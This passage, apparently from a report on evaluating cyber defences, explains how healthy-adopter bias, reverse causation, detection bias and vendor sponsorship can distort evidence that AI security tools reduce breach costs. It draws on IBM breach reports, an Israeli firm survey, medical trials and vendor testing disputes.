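| Left their job | −8.0 points | −6.3 points | −2.2 points | −2.3 points |

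None of the randomized estimates in the table differs clearly from zero, although in the observational comparison participants had lower spending, exercised more and were more likely to stay in their jobs than non-participants. The spending estimates are imprecise, but the 99% confidence interval of the adjusted randomized estimate still excludes the adjusted observational saving of $104.

Jones and colleagues had not planned the observational analysis in advance, which is a reason for some caution. But records from before the program fit the same explanation. In the year before it began, future participants already had medical costs $1,384 lower than nonparticipants did, and they were 8.9 percentage points more likely to have entered a running event in the preceding years.

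Adjustment removed only about a quarter of the false saving, even though the researchers knew a great deal about each employee. A security researcher who adjusts for a company's size and industry has much less information.

However, the participants had taken slightly more sick leave than non-participants before the program began, and fewer of them worked more than 50 hours a week. So the same group of adopters can look better than it should on one outcome and worse than it should on another, and researchers need to check the direction of the bias for each outcome.

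A widely cited meta-analysis had found that medical costs fell by $3.27 for every dollar spent on workplace wellness programs. The Illinois trial ruled out a return that large, along with 84% of 112 earlier estimates of effects on medical spending and absence from work. Many of the earlier studies had agreed with one another, but they would all share the same bias if they compared volunteers with people who had declined to join.

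### What IBM compares

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organizations that suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at these organizations about the costs of the breaches, including investigation, customer notification, legal bills and lost business. IBM, which sells security AI, paid for the study and analyzed the results.

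Organizations that used AI and automation extensively in security had an average cost of USD 3.62 million per breach, compared with USD 5.52 million for those that used neither. The extensive users also found and contained breaches in 204 days, compared with 284 for the non-users. IBM gives no cost for the organizations in between, but the overall average of USD 4.44 million implies that their average was about USD 4.34 million.

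| Use of AI and automation in security | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 | Average breach cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive | 31% | 32% | USD 3.62 million |
| Limited | 36% | 40% | about USD 4.34 million (implied) |
| None | 33% | 28% | USD 5.52 million |

The next edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), reports almost the same gap, with "cost savings" of USD 1.93 million from extensive use. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that AI is "a core control mechanism" for limiting the damage. That is a causal claim based on an observational comparison. The category also combines AI with ordinary automation, which security teams used long before today's AI models.

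The 2025 report lists its limitations near the end. The sample was not scientific, so "statistical inferences, margins of error and confidence intervals can't be applied". Nobody tested whether organizations that declined to take part had different costs. Interviewees may have given inaccurate answers, and some costs are extrapolations. IBM also left organizational characteristics out of the analysis and says nobody can determine how much these would explain, a limitation that bears directly on healthy-adopter bias.

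IBM believes the sample leans towards organizations with more mature privacy or security programs. Maturity could still distort the comparison, because 48% of the organizations reported a high level of security skills shortage, so they clearly weren't all equally mature.

Ponemon Institute (2015) defended its method of estimating breach costs against Verizon, which had based its own estimate on 191 insurance claims. Larry Ponemon, the institute's founder, objected that claims cover only direct costs, and explained that the institute uses only simple statistics because its data do not come from "a scientific sample". His argument about indirect costs is reasonable, but it concerns the average cost of a breach. Even a study that measured every cost perfectly could be wrong about why breaches cost some firms less.

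### Studying only breached firms

Every organization in the report has had a breach, so the report can't show whether AI prevents breaches. It can only show the average cost of a breach, which can move in the opposite direction to the total harm.

A hypothetical group of firms would suffer 20 breaches in a year without an AI tool. Ten would be small breaches costing USD 1 million each, and ten would be large breaches costing USD 7 million each, for a total of USD 80 million and an average of USD 4 million. If the firms adopt a tool that stops eight of the small breaches but none of the large ones, the total falls to USD 72 million, but the average cost of the remaining twelve breaches rises to USD 6 million. In a study of only breached firms, the tool would appear to make breaches more expensive.

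The error can also make the tool look better than it is. Suppose the tool prevents no breaches but detects ten small ones that the firms would otherwise have missed, each costing USD 1 million to handle. The total cost rises to USD 90 million, while the average cost per breach falls from USD 4 million to USD 3 million.

IBM's report also leaves out very small and very large breaches, covering only those that exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records. If AI held a breach to 100,000 records when it would otherwise have reached a million, the firm would enter the sample with an expensive breach, whereas without AI its breach would have been excluded as too large.

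### An example in which the tool does nothing

Suppose 200 firms each have one breach, and AI has no effect on what a breach costs. Half the firms have mature security, meaning tested backups, good records of activity on their networks and enough skilled staff, and their breaches cost USD 3 million each. The other half lack these, and their breaches cost USD 6 million each. Mature firms are also quicker to buy AI, and 80% of them have it, compared with 20% of the rest.

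| | Cost per breach | Firms with AI | Firms without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | USD 3 million | 80 | 20 |
| Not mature | USD 6 million | 20 | 80 |
| Average cost in each group | | USD 3.6 million | USD 5.4 million |

Adopters pay an average of (80 × 3 + 20 × 6) / 100 = USD 3.6 million per breach, and non-adopters pay an average of (20 × 3 + 80 × 6) / 100 = USD 5.4 million. Within each row, firms with and without AI pay the same, so the tool has no effect, yet it appears to save USD 1.8 million per breach, close to IBM's figure.

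These numbers are invented, so they illustrate the bias without measuring it in IBM's data. The result depends heavily on how strongly maturity and adoption are correlated. If 60% of the mature firms and 40% of the others had bought AI, the false saving would be only USD 0.6 million, leaving about two thirds of a gap like IBM's unexplained by this bias.

### How strong the bias would have to be

The E-value measures how strong confounding would have to be to explain a result away. For a ratio RR greater than 1, the formula is

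E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Firms without AI had costs 5.52 / 3.62 = 1.52 times those of heavy users, so the E-value is 1.52 + √(1.52 × 0.52), or about 2.4. To explain the whole gap, an unmeasured weakness would have to be at least 2.4 times as common among firms without AI as among heavy users and make a breach at least 2.4 times as expensive. One ratio can be smaller if the other is larger, as in the invented example, where immaturity is four times as common among non-adopters and doubles the cost. Statisticians designed the formula for ratios of risks, so it is only a rough guide for average costs.

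Whether an E-value of 2.4 is reassuring depends on how large the actual differences between firms are. In IBM's report, the shortage of security skills is a good candidate for a confounder. Organizations with a high shortage paid USD 5.22 million per breach, while those with little or no shortage paid USD 3.65 million. This gap of USD 1.57 million is nearly as large as the one for AI, and a team with enough skilled people is probably also better able to install and run AI tools.

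If that cost ratio of 1.43 is right, staffing alone can't explain the whole AI gap, because a confounder can't produce a ratio larger than its own effect on cost. Staffing could still explain a good part of the gap, and other weaknesses could contribute too. But AI may itself relieve a shortage of staff, in which case some of the difference in staffing is part of the tool's benefit. IBM could begin to separate these effects by comparing heavy AI users with non-users among well-staffed firms only, but the report has no such comparison.

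Geography could also bias the comparison, perhaps in the opposite direction. The average breach cost USD 10.22 million in the United States, where 11% of the organizations were, and about USD 3.7 million elsewhere. If the share of American firms differed by ten percentage points between heavy AI users and non-users, that alone would shift the gap in average breach cost by about USD 0.65 million. The report does not break down AI use by country, but if American firms use more AI than others, the true saving could be larger than the gap suggests.

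### Savings where there should be none

Another way to look for bias is to use a negative control, a comparison in which the intervention cannot plausibly have an effect. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes a study in which people who took their medicine more faithfully had fewer car and workplace accidents. It also cites a study of women on placebo, in which those who took less than 80% of their pills had twice the hip fracture rate and 1.67 times the cancer death rate of the other women. Careful people probably take their pills and also look after themselves in other ways.

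IBM's report contains something close to a negative control. It lists 21 factors associated with cheaper breaches and gives the saving for each. These savings are much smaller than USD 1.9 million because the report measures them against the average breach rather than against firms without the factor. "AI-driven and ML-driven insights" (ML is machine learning) appear to save USD 223,503, and "quantum security tools" appear to save USD 196,951.

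Quantum security tools are meant to protect data from future quantum computers that could break today's encryption. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes the worry that adversaries are stockpiling encrypted data now. No quantum computer could break that encryption when the breaches in IBM's 2025 report happened, so the tools should have saved roughly nothing by guarding against quantum attacks. Yet their apparent saving is 88% of the saving for AI insights, and larger than the USD 162,574 for security tools based on generative AI. The simplest explanation is that a firm preparing for quantum computers already has good security in other areas.

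This check is imperfect because a firm that installs quantum security tools may first list its encrypted data and replace weak encryption, which would also help against ordinary thieves. The USD 27,000 difference between the two savings also can't be taken as the effect of AI, because the buyers of one kind of tool may differ from other firms more than the buyers of the other kind do.

The other factors on the list add to the suspicion. Thirteen of the 21 have savings between USD 184,000 and USD 227,000, even though they are as different as employee training, encryption and software for managing who can log in. The 21 savings total about USD 3.77 million, which would leave a firm that did everything with a breach costing only USD 0.67 million. IBM examined each factor in isolation and does not add them up. Many of the same firms probably contribute to several of the savings, and each tool's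 estimated saving also includes the effect of whatever else those firms do well.

Payments after ransomware attacks, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand money, seem to show the same bias. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites a 2022 study in which 69% of attacked organizations with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Requiring a second proof of identity at login does not obviously help a victim restore its files. The review suggests that organizations with multi-factor authentication have more mature security in general, which helps them recover without paying. The extra login step may also have kept some attackers away from the backups, but anyone comparing firms by a single tool risks crediting it with the effects of their other security measures.

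### Does wider use of AI explain the yearly changes?

The average cost of a breach fell in 2025 for the first time in five years, from USD 4.88 million to USD 4.44 million. IBM attributes the fall to faster containment driven by AI defenses. From the figures in the first IBM table, we can calculate how much of the fall could have come from more organizations using AI.

Assume that the whole gap between the groups is causal, and hold each group's cost at its 2025 level. With the 2024 shares of users, the average would have been

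0.31 × 3.62 + 0.36 × 4.34 + 0.33 × 5.52 = USD 4.506 million.

With the 2025 shares it is

0.32 × 3.62 + 0.40 × 4.34 + 0.28 × 5.52 = USD 4.440 million.

The difference is about USD 66,000, so even on the assumption most favorable to AI, wider use explains only 15% of the USD 440,000 fall.

AI may also have become more effective for each organization that used it, which this calculation doesn't capture. But IBM says of the costs for heavy users and non-users of security AI that "these figures represent a USD 200,000 improvement over last year". The wording suggests that both groups' costs fell by that amount. If so, something other than security AI must have made breaches cheaper for both.

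The use of AI in security increased again in 2026. IBM (2026) reports that about one in four organizations still used no AI or automation in security, down from 28%. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, quotes a security vendor who puts extensive use at 36%. With these shares, the same calculation predicts that the average breach cost would fall by roughly another USD 60,000. Instead it rose by USD 550,000, to a record USD 4.99 million.

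That rise does not prove that AI failed to help, since costs might have risen even more without it. IBM points to attackers' growing use of AI, which is a plausible explanation. But attributing lower costs to AI defenses and higher costs to AI attacks can explain any result. Ponemon also recruits a new set of organizations each year, so part of any change in costs may come from differences in the sample.

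## When the breach comes before the tool: reverse causation and timing

Some firms buy a protective tool because they have just been attacked. This is called reverse causation, because the breach leads to the tool. In a survey, it makes the tool look worse than it is, whereas healthy-adopter bias usually makes a tool look better than it is.

### A useless tool that looks harmful

Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms suffer a breach during a year. Half of them then buy an AI security tool that has no effect on breaches, and so do 10% of the other 900. At the end of the year, a researcher asks every firm whether it has the tool and whether it has had a breach.

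| | Has the tool | Does not have it | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach this year | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| No breach | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Share with a breach | 36% | 6% | 10% |

Users seem to have about six times the risk of non-users, yet all 50 of the breached users bought the tool after the breach.

Even a tool that works can look harmful in this way. Suppose that from the second year on, the tool halves a firm's yearly risk of a breach from 10% to 5%, and that no more firms buy it. If the researcher then asks about breaches in both years, 39% of users and 15% of non-users will report one. Asking only about the second year would give the correct rates, 5% for users and 10% for non-users.

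Reverse causation may explain a finding about American hospitals. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, cite a 2017 study in which hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. An earlier study separated spending before a breach from spending afterwards, and found that hospitals that invested before any breach were less likely to have one later. Separating spending by date removes reverse causation but not healthy-adopter bias, because hospitals that invest early may also be better run.

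There is also some direct evidence that attacks lead to spending. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics Knowledge Guide*, describes a study of American municipal bonds in which IT investment rose after a cyber incident. But von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg (2022), in *More Security, less Harm?*, found that among 493 German firms, those that had experienced more attacks in the past year did not have more advanced security, such as regular penetration tests, once the researchers allowed for other differences. They did find a link among the 122 manufacturers. Because all 493 firms had suffered an incident that cost them money, the study could not show whether a first attack leads firms to buy security.

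Reverse causation might also affect IBM's comparison of breach costs. If the firms with the most expensive breaches bought AI afterwards and were then counted as users, the true saving would be larger than the reported one.

### Why secure firms can suffer more attacks

Knowing the dates does not solve everything, because some firms buy protection early for the good reason that attackers want what they have. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk*, built a causal model to deal with this. It has four main parts:

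- threat, meaning how much attackers are trying to get in;
- exposure, meaning how many ways in there are and how much there is to steal or damage;
- security, meaning how well the firm defends itself;
- harm, meaning what the firm loses.

Threat causes harm, exposure amplifies it and security reduces it. As Moore explains, harm occurs in two steps. An attack may or may not lead to a compromise, and a compromise may lead to a large or small loss. Security and exposure affect both steps.

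Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on a bank, which stops 99% of them, and 50 on a furniture maker, which stops 90%. The bank has ten compromises and the furniture maker has five, so the better-defended firm has twice as many. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* gives financial firms as a real example, since they invest in the best protection and are still compromised often.

Woods and Böhme show that simple statistics can produce absurd results for this reason, such as a link between more security spending, or even installing updates, and more compromises. When researchers account for threat and exposure, security does help explain who gets compromised.

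Differences in exposure can explain far more of the variation in security outcomes than differences in security do. In a study of web-hosting companies covered by *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, the number of internet addresses and domains that a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, such as phishing sites on its servers. Adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Security can still matter, but a company with a hundred times as many sites will have more abuse almost however careful it is. A study that ignores size will therefore mostly measure the effect of size.

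The model also treats security as unobservable, so researchers have to infer it from indicators such as the precautions a firm has adopted or the number of entry points it leaves open to the internet. Owning an AI tool is another indicator, but a firm that bought the tool and ignores its alerts will give the same survey answer as a firm that uses it well.

### How an instrumental variable works

If researchers don't know when firms bought protection, or suspect that users and non-users differ in ways they can't measure, they sometimes use an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how many firms use the protection but has no other connection with the outcome.

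A lottery is the clearest example. Suppose a government gives vouchers for an AI security tool to 1,000 of 2,000 firms, chosen at random. Over the next year, 60% of winners use the tool, and 20% of losers buy and use it without a voucher. In the same year, 8% of winners and 10% of losers have a breach.

The researcher first compares all winners with all losers, whether or not they use the tool. Winners have a breach rate 2 percentage points lower. They are also 40 points more likely to use the tool. If the voucher works only by getting firms to use the tool, those 40 extra users in every 100 firms must account for the 2 breaches avoided:

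effect of the tool = (8% − 10%) / (60% − 20%) = −0.05

So using the tool lowers the risk of a breach by 5 percentage points, at least among firms that use it because of the voucher. Reverse causation can't produce this result, because a breach during the year can't change who won the lottery beforehand. The randomized estimates in the Illinois wellness study came from the same kind of division, with access to the program in place of the voucher.

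The method depends on three conditions. The voucher must substantially change the number of users, which the researcher can check. Winners and losers must start with the same risk, which the lottery ensures on average. And the voucher must affect breaches only through use of the tool. If every winner also got a free security audit, the calculation would attribute the audit's effect to the tool, and the data might not reveal the mistake.

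### The Israeli survey

Governments rarely hold such lotteries, so researchers look for something that resembles one. Gandal and colleagues thought they had found it in a survey by Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics. The bureau sent the survey to 2,500 private businesses in 2020 and 2021, and 2,020 (81%) replied. The response rate was very high because the law required firms to answer.

Firms reported which of twenty security precautions they used, and whether they had "to handle any cyber security attacks" in the past twelve months. They did not report when they had adopted each precaution. But the bureau also asked whether they knew of the government's cyber directives, guidance of more than 140 pages published in June 2017, and whether they had followed them. The researchers analysed the 993 firms that knew of the directives, of which 384 said they had followed them fully and 609 partly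 or not at all.

Full compliance with the 2017 guidance is the instrumental variable, because firms that followed it had probably taken more precautions before the year in which the survey counted incidents.

The calculation can be done roughly by hand. Firms that followed the directives fully used 15.8 precautions on average, and 42% of them had an incident. The other firms used 14.7, and 49% had an incident. The difference is 7 percentage points for 1.1 precautions, or about 6 points per precaution. The researchers also adjusted for things that attract attackers, such as size, industry and use of cloud services, which reduced the figure to 4.7 points.

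A second analysis covered six basic precautions: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption, and software that its maker still supports. The table shows the results of both analyses, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Change in the risk of an incident | Plain regression | With the instrument | 95% interval with the instrument |
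|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra precaution | +2.3 points | −4.7 points | −10.2 to +0.8 |
| All six basic precautions | +9.5 points | −37.9 points | −81 to +5 |

In the plain regression, firms with more precautions have more incidents, but with the instrument they have fewer. For the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenues and use e-commerce and cloud services, the estimated yearly risk of an incident is 80% without the full set of basic precautions and 42% with it.

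The intervals are very wide, and both include a small increase in risk. The p-value is 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Gandal and colleagues still call the results statistically significant, and point out that the results pass a one-sided test, which looks only for evidence that precautions help. The abstract's phrase "robust evidence" seems too strong.

The 80% and 42% also depend on the model subtracting the same 38 points from every firm's risk. A small firm with none of the listed risk factors starts at 26%, so with the six precautions its risk would be −12%. Economists often accept impossible values like this when they only want an average effect, but these values are a reason not to take the percentages for one type of firm literally.

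An earlier version of the study, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises* (Gandal, Riordan and colleagues, 2022), reported an even larger fall, from 69% to 21%, for a different type of large firm. It used four basic precautions, including backups, which are not among the later six. It also used a statistical model that the later version calls inappropriate for this kind of yes-or-no measure.

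### Is following a directive like winning a lottery?

Gandal and colleagues treat a firm's claim of full compliance, their instrument, as a sign of vigilance, not as proof that the firm carried out every page of the guidance. They argue that vigilance is close to random among firms that look alike in the data. Firms that claim full compliance do resemble the others on most of the characteristics in the survey. The researchers also consider it "quite reasonable" that vigilance prevents incidents only by leading firms to take precautions. Finally, attackers mostly can't see which firms are vigilant, so they can't choose their targets that way.

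The weak point is the claim that vigilance works only through precautions. A vigilant firm may also warn its staff about a new scam, check that its backups work, or notice that someone has switched off the malware scanner. A list of yes-or-no answers may not record any of this. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* concludes from its eighteen studies that how a firm implements a precaution seems to matter more than whether the firm has it. If that's right, vigilant firms will have fewer incidents than other firms with the same answers, and the calculation will count the difference as an effect of the precautions.

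The problem is worse for the six basic precautions. Firms with all six used 18 of the 20 precautions on average, while other firms used 13. So even if vigilance worked only through precautions, the 38 points would include the effect of the other 14 precautions.

The method also magnifies small errors in the instrument. After adjustment, firms that followed the directives were 15 points more likely to have all six precautions, and the published estimates imply that they had about 6 points fewer incidents. Dividing the incident gap by the precaution gap gives the estimated effect of roughly 38 points. Each point of the incident gap that has another cause therefore inflates the estimate by about 6.5 points. If half the incident gap came from other good habits, the effect would be 19 points.

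Some differences between the groups are too small to matter much. For example, 41% of the firms that followed the directives were international, compared with 47% of the others. Even if being international added 10 percentage points to a firm's risk, this difference would explain only 0.6 points of the gap, or about 4 of the 38.

Other errors could make the estimate too low instead. Gandal and colleagues admit, for example, that some firms may have followed the directives because of an incident. The study is good evidence that the plain regression can't be trusted and some evidence that precautions help, but poor evidence of how much they help. We would have learned a lot more if the researchers had also asked when each firm adopted each precaution.

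### Timing errors that flatter a tool

The same purchases that make a tool look harmful in a survey can make it look effective in a customer story. In the first example, 50 firms bought a useless tool after a breach. All 50 had a breach in the first year, and at the ordinary risk of 10%, about five will have one in the second. The seller can truthfully report that breaches among these customers fell by about 90%.

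This is regression to the mean. An unusually bad year is partly bad luck, and the next one is likely to be closer to normal whatever the firm buys. The fall would be smaller if breached firms were at higher risk. With a true risk of 30% a year, breaches would fall from 50 to 15, which is still a 70% drop with a useless tool. Any before-and-after case study that starts with a crisis has this problem. Researchers can address it by comparing the firm's improvement with that of firms that had an equally bad year and didn't buy the tool.

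Customer lists can also mislead through survivorship bias, because unhappy customers leave. Suppose 100 firms install a tool and 20 of them have a breach in the first year. Half of those 20 switch to another product, as do 4 of the other 80. The seller then studies its 86 remaining customers and finds that 10 of them, or 12%, had a breach, when the true figure is 20%.

Security companies do analyse such lists. In *A Data-Driven View of Cyber Risk Structure*, Matsukawa used data from 2,014 enterprises that "continuously used" a TrendAI product to find out why firms with similar risk scores suffered different amounts of damage. Restricting the data to continuous users may do little harm for that purpose. The same list would be a bad basis for claiming that the product prevents damage, because a fair count has to include every firm that installed it.

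Faster detection causes a subtler error called lead-time bias, which doctors know from cancer screening. Suppose a man will die of a cancer at 70 whatever anyone does. If his symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, he lives three more years after it. If screening finds the cancer at 62, he lives eight more. Screening therefore raises five-year survival among men like him from 0% to 100%, even though none of them lives any longer.

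Suppose an intruder breaks into a network on day 0 and locks the firm's files on day 30. Without an AI tool, the security team notices on day 29. With it, the team notices on day 10 but fails to get the intruder out, so the firm still loses the same files on day 30. The seller could nevertheless report that customers now have twenty days between detection and damage instead of one.

Early detection gives the team a chance to stop the attack, and a good team will often take it. To see whether it did, researchers should count what the firm lost and measure time from the break-in rather than from the first alert. The date of the break-in is often estimated from activity logs, so a tool that keeps better logs may reveal that intruders arrived earlier, which makes intrusions appear to last longer.

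### When better detection looks like more attacks

Better detection can also make a tool look worse than it is, a problem called detection bias. Suppose a firm has 20 intrusions a year and notices half of them. It installs a tool that prevents 5 and helps the team notice 12 of the remaining 15. Intrusions have fallen by a quarter, but the firm's records show a rise from 10 to 12.

Differences in how well firms detect attacks probably affect the Israeli figures. Gandal and colleagues wrote in 2022 that firms which invest less in security may not even know they have been attacked, so the true benefit of precautions is likely to be larger than their estimate. The survey also counted failed attempts as incidents if the firm's security team had to deal with them, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. A firm with good monitoring and a busy security team will therefore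 have more incidents to report. This could explain part of the positive link between precautions and incidents in the plain regression. The researchers attribute that link to firms buying precautions after an attack and to attackers choosing attractive targets.

Survey answers can even depend on which employee takes the call. In the German survey, von Skarczinski and colleagues found that IT staff reported better security and higher costs than other employees did, but less disruption to their systems. The researchers couldn't tell whether IT staff were better informed or were describing their own work too favorably.

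Researchers can get around the problem by counting events that a firm would notice with or without the tool, such as ransomware that stops its work. Insurance claims are useful for the same reason, since a claim normally involves a real loss, although firms don't claim for every loss. For intrusions that are harder to notice, researchers could pay one outside team to search the networks of users and non-users in the same way, without telling the team which firms have the tool. The team would need to rely on records that both groups keep, because the AI tool's logs would reveal which firms use it and make their intrusions easier to find.

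## Sponsorship, selective publication and pre-registration

A company can run sound studies of its own AI tool and still give a false picture of it by publishing only the favourable ones. Much of the evidence on cyber defence comes from vendor-sponsored studies (those that a seller of the intervention pays for, runs or publishes) or from other companies with an interest in the result. Eleven of the eighteen studies in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* came from industry.

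A sponsor can influence what the public learns by choosing what to study, what to compare the product with, which outcomes to report, and whether to publish. None of these choices involves falsifying data, so a reader who checks only how carefully researchers ran a published study may not notice the influence.

### What sponsorship does to medical studies

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Each paper had examined a collection of such studies. Industry studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if half of the other studies found that it worked, about 64% of the industry studies would. Industry studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable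 overall conclusion.

Careless research does not explain the difference between industry-sponsored studies and others. Both groups randomized and kept track of patients equally well, and industry studies were better at concealing who received which treatment. But the conclusions of industry studies matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues conclude that industry studies have a bias that the standard checks don't detect.

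However, this comparison is observational. Companies may fund trials of products that already look promising, in which case some of the extra successes are real. The reviewers rate the certainty as moderate for the finding on results and low for the finding on conclusions.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 of the most cited trials from those years, all with at least some industry funding. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for trials in general, because doctors are more likely to cite successful trials.

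### Choosing the question and the comparator

Sponsors pay for studies of things they can sell. A company that sells an AI triage tool has no reason to test whether a SOC could shorten its alert queue just as much by deleting the detection rules that cause most of its false alarms. Deleting rules takes only staff time and gives nobody a product to sell, so nobody else has much reason to pay for the study either.

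Convenience also affects what gets studied. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour) calls this the searchlight effect. Researchers can scan a company's web and mail servers from outside, so they often study how companies set these up. They need the company's help to study its internal network, and few researchers have done this. We therefore can't infer much about whether a security measure works from a lack of published evidence for it.

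The choice of comparator can make a small benefit look large. Suppose analysts take 30 minutes per alert with their old software, 20 minutes with a vendor's new software when its AI features are off, and 18 minutes when they are on. The vendor can truthfully report that its AI product saves 40% of the time. But the AI reduces the time by only 10%, from 20 minutes to 18, and the rest of the saving comes from a better screen layout. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, therefore advises giving the comparison group the same interface with the AI disabled. The 40% figure is still the right one for a manager deciding whether to replace the old software, but it does not isolate the effect of the AI.

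### Choosing among outcomes

Most studies measure many outcomes, and some will look good by luck. If a tool does nothing and researchers test one outcome, the usual statistical threshold gives a 2.5% chance of a false benefit. If they test twenty unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one false benefit is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Medical researchers deal with this by naming one primary outcome in advance and using it to judge whether the trial succeeded.

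Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined how trial results changed once researchers had to declare their primary outcome in advance. They studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward.

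Researchers had entered outcomes in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had not declared a primary outcome, they could have presented many of these trials as successes.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. Companies had not withdrawn their support, since 23 of the 25 later trials received industry money or free drugs. The trials had not switched to tougher comparators either, since about 60% used a placebo in both periods.

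The later trials more often measured final outcomes, on which success is harder. This may explain part of the fall in success rates, though the study did not test it. More than half of the earlier trials had a surrogate such as blood pressure or the width of an artery as their primary outcome, compared with four of the later ones. The change in outcomes can't explain the whole fall, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events, roughly 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

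The dates are a bigger problem for the claim that registration caused the change. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before then. Researchers registered the later trials before publishing the results, but mostly not before starting the trials. Heart treatment also changed a great deal between the two periods, so new drugs may have had less left to improve. The study gives good reason to suspect that freedom to choose outcomes had inflated the earlier success rate, but it can't show by how much.

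### Trials that never appeared

The clearest measurement of selective publication comes from antidepressant trials. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to report all its main trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the failures. Psychiatrist Erick Turner and his co-workers could therefore compare the FDA's complete list with the trials published in journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) covers 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients.

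| The FDA's view of the trial | Journals presented it as positive | Journals presented it as not positive | Nobody published it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared successful, but the FDA's files showed success in only 38 of 74 (51%). The drugs still worked better than placebo in the full data, but the average effect reported in the journals was 32% larger.

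A later study, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, covers 105 trials, including these 74, and shows how failed trials can be published as successes. In ten cases, the published article left out unfavorable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome with a secondary one. Another five articles reported that the main result was not significant but still concluded in the abstract that the drug worked.

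Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%. Journals exaggerated the average effect half as much as before, and hardly at all when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Four drugs are a small sample, but the researchers credit the improvement to changes in law and in journals' policies, as well as bad publicity.

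The improvement also varied by drug. For the two newest drugs, the journal articles matched the FDA's conclusions on every trial. The manufacturer of vilazodone had run seven trials, but doctors could read only the two that succeeded.

Nobody can compile a table like this for AI security tools, because no regulator receives every trial. Outsiders don't know how many studies vendors have run or how many failed.

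### Licence terms and the NSS Labs dispute

Outsiders could fill part of the gap by testing the products, but many software licences forbid customers to publish test results without the seller's permission. These terms are known as DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s found that Oracle's database software performed poorly. In 2003 a New York court barred Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from using such a clause, but other companies still have similar terms. Sellers can use them to allow the publication of good results and block bad ones, which biases the published evidence in the same way as not publishing failed drug trials.

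Sellers of security software have a legitimate worry that testers will configure it badly. The software has many settings, and a tester who leaves its main protections off will get a poor result that reveals little about the product.

Both concerns came up in a dispute between CrowdStrike, a large security company, and NSS Labs, a commercial tester of security products. In February 2017 CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS from publishing a test of its software. It argued that NSS had broken the software's licence terms and that the test was incomplete. The judge refused, and NSS published an unfavorable rating.

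In September 2018 NSS sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and an industry standards body, accusing them of conspiring to restrict independent testing. The case never went to trial. CrowdStrike and NSS settled in May 2019, and NSS withdrew its 2017 result, stating that it had not configured the software properly. Because the settlement terms are confidential, outsiders can't tell how much NSS was motivated by the evidence and how much by a wish to end the dispute. NSS closed in October 2020.

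### Vendors leave the MITRE evaluations

Vendors can also let a neutral organization test their products. Since 2019 MITRE, an American non-profit, has run a yearly evaluation of software that detects intruders on laptops and servers. MITRE announces which kind of attacker it will imitate, carries out the attack in a test network, and records which steps each product detects. Vendors choose whether to take part, and Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) counts fewer of them each year, from 30 in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

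Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew from the 2025 round. Selvaraj (2025) announced Microsoft's withdrawal in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, saying the company wanted to concentrate on its own security program and new products. The other two companies gave similar reasons. Only six months earlier, Microsoft had been using its MITRE results in its marketing (Infosecurity Magazine, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025).

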